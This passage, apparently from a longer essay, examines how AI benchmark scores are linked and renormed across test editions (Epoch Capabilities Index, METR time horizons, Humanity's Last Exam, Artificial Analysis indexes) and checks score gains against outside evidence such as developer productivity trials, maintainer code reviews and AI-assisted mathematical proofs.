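In the example, B's lead over A is about the same on both tests. If it had been twice as large on the new test, that test would separate models twice as sharply, and the conversion would have to allow for that. Two shared models are just enough to estimate how the tests differ in difficulty and sharpness, but those two estimates can be made to fit almost any pair of results, so checking the conversion requires at least a third shared model.

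Anchor questions serve the same purpose when nobody can take both tests. If two groups answer the same 20 questions, their scores on them show how far apart the groups are in ability. Each group's scores on the rest of its test then show how difficult those other questions were.

### How training breaks the link

Anchor questions work only if they are as difficult for the second group as for the first. Suppose models from 2026 are no more able than models from 2024, but solve 73 percent of the anchors instead of 50 percent because the anchors were in their training data. If the anchors have a discrimination of 1, the 2026 models' estimated ability will be one unit too high.

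The newer models also solve 40 percent of a set of new questions that no model has trained on. Because the calculation overrates these models by one unit, it also overrates the difficulty of the new questions by one unit. Any model that takes the new questions later will score one unit too high because a few shared questions, the anchors, were contaminated, even if that model has never seen the anchors.

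Using shared models instead of shared questions does not remove the problem. If A and B had trained on the old benchmark and scored half a unit too high on it, the new benchmark would look half a unit harder than it is, and C's converted score would be half a unit too high.

Checking the anchors for item bias does not help if all of them have leaked. It is safer to keep a private set of questions used only for linking. A private set matters most in long chains of tests. Nine links with independent random errors of 0.2 units each have a combined error of 0.6, but if every link inflates scores by 0.2 units, the errors add up to 1.8.

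### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to link many AI benchmarks at once is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Ho and colleagues developed the method with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so four-fifths were missing. The formula is the one for a single question, applied to a whole benchmark:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

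C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which measures how sharply it separates models. A computer searches for the values of all three that best fit the scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates slope with two equally difficult benchmarks. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

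As with single questions, the scores do not fix a zero point. They do not fix the size of the unit either, so somebody has to choose both. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Because they were released less than 14 months apart, that choice sets the pace between them at about 18 points a year.

The two reference models have no margin of error because their scores are fixed by definition. Every other model's margin describes its position relative to them. In the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 (range 152 to 158) and GPT-5.2 scores 152 (range 149 to 157), so their order is uncertain. The original GPT-4 has a range of 115 to 133, which makes the early part of the trend much less certain than the recent part.

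An old model's score can also change without retesting. Epoch AI refits the whole table as results come in, and a new benchmark can alter the estimated difficulty of the others. In contrast, an IQ score recorded in 1990 does not change.

### What the trend shows

On Ho and colleagues' original scale, the capability of the best available model rose by 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend continues across several generations of saturated benchmarks, so it covers more progress than any single benchmark could measure. It is good evidence that newer models do better on a wide range of tests, if one accepts a single number as a summary of them.

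A common scale is weaker evidence about changes in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found that progress had been 1.95 times as fast since April 2024 as before, just short of the doubling they were looking for. But when they tested their procedure on simulated histories in which progress never sped up, it detected an acceleration in 38 percent of them. Epoch later estimated that the pace had increased by 90 percent, and by 40 percent on a separate measure from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

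The agreement between the two measures gives some support for a real acceleration, but both may be biased in the same way. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and other multi-step reasoning, which developers were then training models to do. An index that adds more of these tests may rise faster partly because its content has shifted towards the models' strengths. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* acknowledges that the metrics showing an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

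Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. Epoch AI notes that developers can train for particular tests and choose which results to publish. It runs many tests itself, which reduces the problem of selective publication but doesn't help with training for the tests. The mix of tests matters too, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight without adding any information.

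### Are the steps equal?

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, and suggests that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The benchmark scores cannot establish this. Let c be the exponential of C, and d the exponential of D. Then

1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))) = c^α/(c^α + d^α)

The two sides give the same prediction for every model and benchmark, so no result could favour one over the other. But if C rises by the same amount each year, c rises by the same percentage each year. A graph of C over time would then be a straight line and a graph of c an exponential curve, though both would describe the same scores.

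Ho and colleagues compared their capability scale with METR's measure, which estimates the length of task a model can complete, in human working time. The logarithm of that time rises in a nearly straight line with estimated capability (R² = 0.85). By their formula, a rise of 0.55 units, or a year of average progress, multiplies the time by 7.6. Each such year therefore adds the same amount to the capability score but adds more to METR's task length than all earlier progress combined.

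The ECI's steps count as equal because of the S-shaped curve in its formula, much as IQ points do because of the bell curve. A change of scale would not alter the order of models or remove large differences in a model's expected scores on particular tests. It could change how much AI appears to have improved in one year compared with another, so a claim that it improved twice as much needs some reason outside the benchmarks to prefer one scale.

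### Adaptive tests instead of new editions

Developers can replace a benchmark gradually if they know how difficult each question is. Fluid Benchmarking, an adaptive method by Hofmann and colleagues, already gives weak models easy questions and strong models hard ones, and scores them all on a single scale.

On MMLU, this way of choosing questions gave more valid and less noisy results than a random selection with fifty times as many questions. With only ten questions per benchmark, the ranking it predicted on a second test of the same skill was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method. Fluctuations in results between successive stages of a model's training fell by more than half.

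Test makers could also use this method to renew a test in a better way. Every few months, they could add some hard questions, have models answer them alongside old ones, and retire the easiest, which would avoid a sudden break. The new questions should measure the same skill as the old ones, because Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with one scale for all six of their benchmarks than with a separate scale for each.

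Leaked questions are a particular danger for adaptive tests. If a model has memorised the answer to a question rated very hard, the system raises its estimate of the model's ability and picks another very hard question. A few such answers can noticeably change the result of a 50-question test, but they would hardly matter among the thousands of questions in MMLU.

### Questions that models had failed

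Makers of hard benchmarks often test candidate questions on the best current models and keep the ones the models get wrong. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) this way. Experts in many fields submitted questions, and the makers tried each one on several leading models. They kept a short-answer question only if every model got it wrong, but they allowed one correct answer on a multiple-choice question because it might have been a lucky guess. Experts then reviewed the remaining questions.

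Removing the questions that a model solves from a new test makes its first score too low. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each of 500 questions and no chance of solving another 500. It tries all of them once, and the test's makers remove the 100 it solves. If it tries the remaining 900 again, it will solve about 80, so its score will rise from 0 to 9 percent although the model has not changed.

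The filter is also biased against the models used for filtering. Suppose models X and Y each solve 500 of 1,000 candidate questions, with 350 in common. If the makers keep only the 500 questions that X failed, X scores 0 and Y scores 30 percent (150 of 500), although they did equally well on the full set. A researcher who used X to link the new benchmark to an old one would greatly overestimate the new benchmark's difficulty and overrate every later model.

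Defective questions get through the filter more easily than sound ones, because hardly any model gives the wrong answer listed in the key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and the filter removes the 80 percent of the other 950 that models solve. That leaves 190 sound questions and about 50 defective ones, so the defective share rises from 5 to 21 percent. This may help explain why physicists found so many unusable questions in the physics part of HLE.

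The best score on HLE in early 2025 was 8 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. The rise overstates how much the models themselves improved, because the filter lowered the first score and tools raised the second. But most of the rise would remain even if the best model of early 2025 would have scored 20 percent on equally hard, unfiltered questions.

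HLE now has a successor, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, describes it in *AI Model Evaluations* as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge, which models answer without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on HLE-Diamond in October 2026.

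That result cannot be compared directly with the earlier scores. Removing defective questions raises scores, while removing questions that current models can solve lowers them, so a revision that did both could move scores in either direction. The 68 and 74.2 percent also come from different models, one with tools and one without. Putting the two sets on a common scale would require testing several models on both under the same conditions, preferably models that were not used to choose the questions.

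### Time horizons

METR's scale avoids percentages and arbitrary points by using human working time. As Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, explains, researchers first time skilled people on a range of tasks. They then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent. In a formula, with t for the task's length and h for the time horizon,

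P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

This is item response theory again, with the logarithm of human completion time as the difficulty and β as the discrimination. If β is 1, a model with a time horizon of eight hours has a 33 percent chance of completing a 16-hour task. Its chance reaches 80 percent only on tasks of two hours or less.

METR's time horizon resembles Binet's mental age. Binet's scale compared a child with typical children of some age, and METR's rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. Both measures are easy to picture but also easy to take too literally. A child with a mental age of six was not like a six-year-old in every way, and a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a day's work in an office, where tasks are less clearly defined.

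Working time has no upper limit like the one that made mental age useless for adults, but longer tasks are not always harder. Copying out 10,000 numbers takes a person all day and requires little skill, while a proof may depend on one idea. The measured time also depends on whom the researchers time. In METR's original study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a piece of software's maintainers to fix problems in it.

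Measuring tasks by how long they take people links a successor test directly to the old one. A two-hour task from an old collection and a two-hour task from a new one are at the same point on the scale, even if no model has tried both. METR soon needed this link because most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR released a revised collection, Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones.

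The revision extended the range and also changed the results. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that the estimated pace of progress rose to about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. So tasks that take humans the same time are not fully interchangeable, and part of a trend can depend on which tasks are included.

METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, again tenfold a year. It also gives time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried its coding and optimisation tasks.

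The estimates become unreliable when models can solve most of even the longest tasks. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours and a model solves 75 percent of them. Its estimated time horizon is then 24 hours if β is 1, but 38 hours if β is 0.7 and 19 hours if β is 1.3. Only longer tasks can show which estimate is right, and timing people on them is slow. Having three people each complete 20 tasks of 100 hours would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. At the current pace, models might be able to solve most of those tasks too before the results were in.

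### Revising a composite index

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index and replaces some of them as they become less useful. Version 4.0 removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, which it called saturated, and gave more weight to private test sets (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5, which followed in the autumn, has nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general.

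These revisions look like renorming, because the same model's score drops when the index is reset. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) compares models' scores before and after the resets. The typical model kept between 56 and 88 percent of its old score, depending on the revision, so a score of 60 would fall to between 34 and 53.

Renorming in the strict sense keeps the questions and changes only the comparison group, so it cannot reverse the order of two people of the same age who took the same test. A new version of the index changes what models have to do, which can reorder them. For example, a model that is good at long office tasks gains when those tasks get more weight. The index also has no equivalent of an IQ of 100, which marks the average in every edition. New editions of the Wechsler tests change some content too, but the publisher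 gives both the old and new editions to the same people and reports the difference in scores.

Even minor maintenance can change the scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected some grading errors in August 2026, scores rose slightly and the ranking stayed largely the same. A plot of the index over time would show that rise as progress, even though the models had not changed.

One part of the index does work like a set of norms. In AA-Briefcase, a test built around business projects lasting several weeks, judges compare models' work in pairs and the results become chess-style ratings. The company sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000 and converts each rating R to a score between 0 and 1:

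score = (R − 500)/2000

GPT-5.5 therefore gets 0.25, and a model rated 1,500 gets 0.5. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so stronger models added later do not lower it. It may change the reference values as models improve, which would be true renorming.

Zhang and colleagues needed a continuous series, so they linked the versions themselves, with a method close to Flynn's. They assumed that

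log(index) = quality of the model + effect of the version

and estimated both from models that appear in more than one version. They also fitted a model like Epoch's to the separate benchmark results, and treated a benchmark as a new one whenever a change of method had altered its scores. GPT-4o, from May 2024, has results on 17 of these tests between 2024 and 2026, so it connects many of them.

The two methods ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. The order therefore depends little on which linking method is used, though both methods use the same company's data and would share any bias in it. Most leaderboard readers will not do such calculations, but they can avoid treating scores on different scales as one series. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) keeps the totals for versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields, and lists a model without a version 5.0 result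 as not available, even if it has an older score.

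## Checking score gains against results outside the test

Linking puts many benchmarks on one scale, but the scale still contains only test scores. If developers train for all the benchmarks at once, scores on it will rise whether or not the models have become more useful. Test-takers' achievements outside the test are a different kind of evidence. Flynn relied on this evidence in 1987, when he argued that the Dutch gains could not be gains in intelligence.

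### The renaissance Flynn could not find

Flynn first assumed that IQ tests measure intelligence. If they do, the Dutch gains should have made exceptional ability common and so led to more discoveries, inventions and great books. He saw no such cultural renaissance in the Netherlands. Because he trusted the other steps in the argument, he rejected the assumption and concluded that the tests measure something weaker than intelligence.

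One problem with Flynn's argument is that the recruits of 1981 and 1982 were still in their twenties when he published it, too young for most of them to have done their best work.

A higher average may also not mean many more geniuses, because scores can bunch together as they rise, as they did among Danish men born in 1980. If those men's scores followed a bell curve, 0.54 percent would be above 140, compared with 0.38 percent for men born in 1940. Had the spread stayed as wide as in 1940, the figure would have been 1.9 percent. The rise from 0.38 to 0.54 percent is too small to make anyone expect a renaissance. Not every country shows this narrowing, though, and Flynn's Dutch figures don't establish what happened among the highest scorers.

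Achievement is also hard to count. The Nobel committees award about the same number of prizes every year however good the candidates are, so a count of prizes doesn't show progress, much as renormed scores don't. The number of patents and scientific papers can grow, but it depends on patent law, research budgets and how many people universities employ. And if earlier scientists made the easier discoveries, a later generation may need more ability just to make discoveries at the same rate.

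Flynn changed his mind and came to think the paradox of rising IQ scores could be resolved. *Solving the IQ Puzzle* still says that either today's children are far brighter than their parents or IQ tests are, at least in some circumstances, poor measures of intelligence. But in his later account, people had acquired particular habits of abstract thought that matter in modern life, without any general increase in brainpower. That would explain why no renaissance followed, since a habit of classifying things can make someone better at office work without making them a genius. He did not think these habits had made people wise, and in the subtitle of his lecture *Beyond the Flynn Effect* he promises to solve every outstanding problem "except enhancing wisdom".

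### What an outside check needs

An outcome is useful as an outside check only if nobody trained towards it, since otherwise it is another test. It should also come from the same period as the scores, and the comparison has to separate the effect of ability on the outcome from other causes, such as bigger research budgets.

With AI, researchers can measure outcomes within hours instead of decades, and can randomly assign people to models. But it is harder to find an outcome that no model was trained for, because companies train their models for whatever customers will pay for.

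### Do programmers work faster?

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

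METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) gives separate estimates for returning and newly recruited developers.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, but neither rules out that AI made no difference. They are also probably too low. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and these are likely to be the people it helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not time the work reliably when developers ran several agents at once. Even the first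 trial had some selection of tasks. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are not a reliable check on score gains. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The trial in which AI slowed developers down was running at that time, though with different people. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

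People lose time writing instructions and checking results even when a model is capable, so a slowdown in early 2025 doesn't show that benchmark gains were false. A better check would compare an older model with a newer one on the same work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did this. Participants had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI, the pilot avoided the problem of participants refusing to work without it. But it tested only one task, and the model could measure its own progress on that task by timing the script.

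Gains in one part of a job can also be lost in another. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them. Coding became more productive, but firms' software output did not rise by as much. With AI agents, reviewing code took longer and more of it needed revision. Someone who looked only at finished software would have underestimated the improvement in coding, just as Flynn, by looking for masterpieces, may have underestimated what the Dutch recruits could do.

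### Would anyone accept the code?

A more direct check is to give a benchmark's answers to the people who would have to use them. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has abandoned, uses automatic tests to judge software repairs, but in a real project a maintainer decides whether to accept a repair. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 repairs by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers which repairs came from AI.

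The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so that a model whose code the maintainers accepted 34 percent of the time would score 50. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have accepted about half of the model repairs that passed the tests. Some of these were merely untidy, but others broke other code or failed to fix the bug.

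METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer would revise the code after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections for style.

When judging score gains, whether the gap grows matters more than its size. If the gap stayed at 24 points, maintainers' acceptance rate would rise by a point for every point gained on the benchmark. METR estimates that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the standard error is 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The review is therefore good evidence that the scores overstated how much of the code was usable, but weak evidence that the gains were also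 overstated.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured how its agents do on work that its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated share of tasks the agents completed without human help rose.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
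| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9 times |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6 times |

These are real tasks, and nobody chose them to make a model look good. But the researchers decide what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed. The success rate would rise without any gain in ability if they learned which tasks agents handle well, and it would understate the gain if they began delegating harder ones. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

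The grading is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes using an AI classifier to judge success and excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison. In the earlier figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so a count of unaided successes leaves out a lot of useful work.

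OpenAI's results are compatible with the time horizons of up to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), because the two may measure human time differently. With β = 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete 90 percent of three-hour tasks, about twice the 46 percent OpenAI observed. But the contractors in METR's first study were 5 to 18 times slower than a project's own maintainers. If a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours would take an outsider 15 to 54 hours, the predicted success rate is between 33 and 64 percent, a range that includes OpenAI's figure.

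### Problems with no known answer

Mathematics provided much stronger outside evidence in 2026, because a model can't memorise the solution to a problem nobody has solved. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), including a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers.

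The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a particularly clear case. It held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve, and many other results depended on it. OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the main algorithm for the paper's refutation ten days earlier, with no human input. Neither company could have trained its model on the other's published answer.

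Impressive examples can still mislead if nobody counts the failures. A company could try ten thousand problems and announce only the three it solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, avoids this by starting from a fixed list of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. Thirty-two of them were resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the rate was at most about half a problem every six months. The number of mathematicians and their funding cannot have changed enough in half a year to explain the difference.

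Flynn looked for a rise in achievement like this and did not find it. Leaked answers therefore cannot explain the models' progress in mathematics, and neither can knowledge of a test format, since a conjecture does not come with four options or a predictable style of question. Models benefit from having read an enormous amount of mathematics, as mathematicians do.

The results also span analysis, number theory and the theory of computation, and djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

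The results show much less about ability outside mathematics and related fields. A person who proves a famous conjecture can probably also supervise a student or judge a research plan, because those abilities tend to go together in mathematicians, but nobody has established that they do in language models. Mathematics also suits current training methods, because a computer can check a proof and reward the model for it. Finally, a proof by an unreleased model is only indirect evidence about the benchmark scores of released models.

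### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, benchmarks are becoming less representative of work in general, because nearly all of them consist of verifiable tasks.

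All three took part in the experiment they cite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional computing power and web access. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as they would any submission. The answers were not online.

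The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those in the original papers, then dismissed them based on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws during the work, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. They finished with more than half of the budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, failed in much the same way on one of the two questions.

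The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and the experiment had no comparison group of human newcomers attempting the same questions in six days. The marks are so low, though, that reviewer bias probably doesn't explain all of the failure. A bigger limitation is that the experiment covers only one moment, so it shows that a gap exists in AI research but can't show that the gap is growing.

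There is also evidence of progress on less tidy work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the same project's first experiment, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed help once, after forgetting where it had stored some credentials. Kinniment and colleagues also find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. However, Apple has clear rules for which apps it accepts, and making a simple app takes far less judgement than choosing a research question.

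Much of the evidence for very fast progress comes from verifiable tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Because the estimate is based on test scores, it provides little evidence about open-ended work.

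The best way to test whether the gap between automatic scores and human judgement is widening would be to grade the same work both ways over several years. METR's maintainer review comes closest, because it applied both to the same software repairs. It found slower progress under human judgement, but the difference was not reliable, and the newest model it covered is from 2025.

Even if the gap did grow, that would not show that models were gaining only on verifiable tasks. Suppose a single ability governs both kinds of task, and open-ended ones are three units harder. With a discrimination of 1, a model two units below the difficulty of the verifiable tasks solves 12 percent of them and 1 percent of the open-ended ones. After its ability rises by 3.5 units, it solves 82 and 18 percent, so the gap grows from 11 points to 64. After another 2.5 units, it solves 98 and 73 percent, and the gap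 shrinks to 25. The percentages alone therefore can't show whether models will keep lagging on open-ended tasks or catch up later.

### How the sceptical case has held up

In *Line Goes Up?* (February 2025), James Fodor argues against benchmarks in general. He says that few benchmark makers provide evidence that success on their tasks goes with success at real work, and that a task that requires intelligence in people may not require it in machines. For example, he suggests that models might reach the right number on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems with numerical answers, through superficial tricks without understanding the mathematics.

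Later results have largely removed that doubt for mathematics, since a trick for guessing numbers does not produce a long proof that Lean accepts. Some of Fodor's evidence that models are brittle is also out of date. He cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy on physics questions fell from 65 to 26 percent when a program generated new ones. The two models from 2026 tested on altered programming tasks lost far less accuracy and still solved most of the tasks. The comparison is rough because the subjects and the kinds of change differ, but a broad claim that language models lack robust competence is now much harder to defend.

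His doubts about relevance have held up better. He objected that RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning assignments, could not show whether models would make good AI researchers, because its tasks were fairly small, clearly defined and separate from one another. The models could also try many slightly different solutions and check the score of each. Eighteen months later, Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on research questions without a score, and the agents could not tell when they had answered a question properly.
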